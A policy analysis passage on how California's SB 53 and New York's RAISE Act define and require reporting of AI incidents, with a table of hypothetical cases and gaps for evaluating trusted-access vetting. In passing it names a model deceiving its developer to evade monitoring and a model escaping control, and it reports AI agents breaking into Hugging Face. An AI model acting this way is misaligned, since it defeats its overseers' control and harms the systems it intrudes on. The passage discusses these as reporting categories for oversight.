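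- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
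- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definitions. The main difference is the reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, while the New York General Business Law's *Reporting* (2026) section gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

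These definitions leave out most of what a study of access restrictions would need.

| Hypothetical event | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody has been hurt | No |
| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage | Unclear, because the cyberattack clause requires a lack of meaningful human oversight |
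| Criminals do the same damage with an open-weight model trained below the computing threshold | No |
| A vetting program turns away someone who wants to build a weapon | No |

The third row is the most serious gap for judging trusted access, which exists largely to stop people from directing models to do harm. Both laws also exclude harm from information that was publicly available in similar form from a source other than AI. This exclusion is sensible, but it means the reports can't be used to count cases where the attacker had an easy substitute.

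The fourth kind of incident is the only one that requires no injury or damage, so it is the closest the laws come to requiring reports of near misses. It did not cover the best-known near miss, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The European Union's AI Act did cover the break-in, and OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, but Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*) warns that future incidents may fall outside that law too.

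*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Outsiders will see even less, because California and New York both keep the incident reports confidential and publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

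SB 53 requires developers to publish any general restrictions on a new model's use when they release it, which gives researchers a dated record of the rules. But the incident form requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. To evaluate vetting, a regulator would also need to know whether the developer had vetted the user and whether a safeguard had flagged that user before. It would also need the number of users at each level of access to calculate incident rates.
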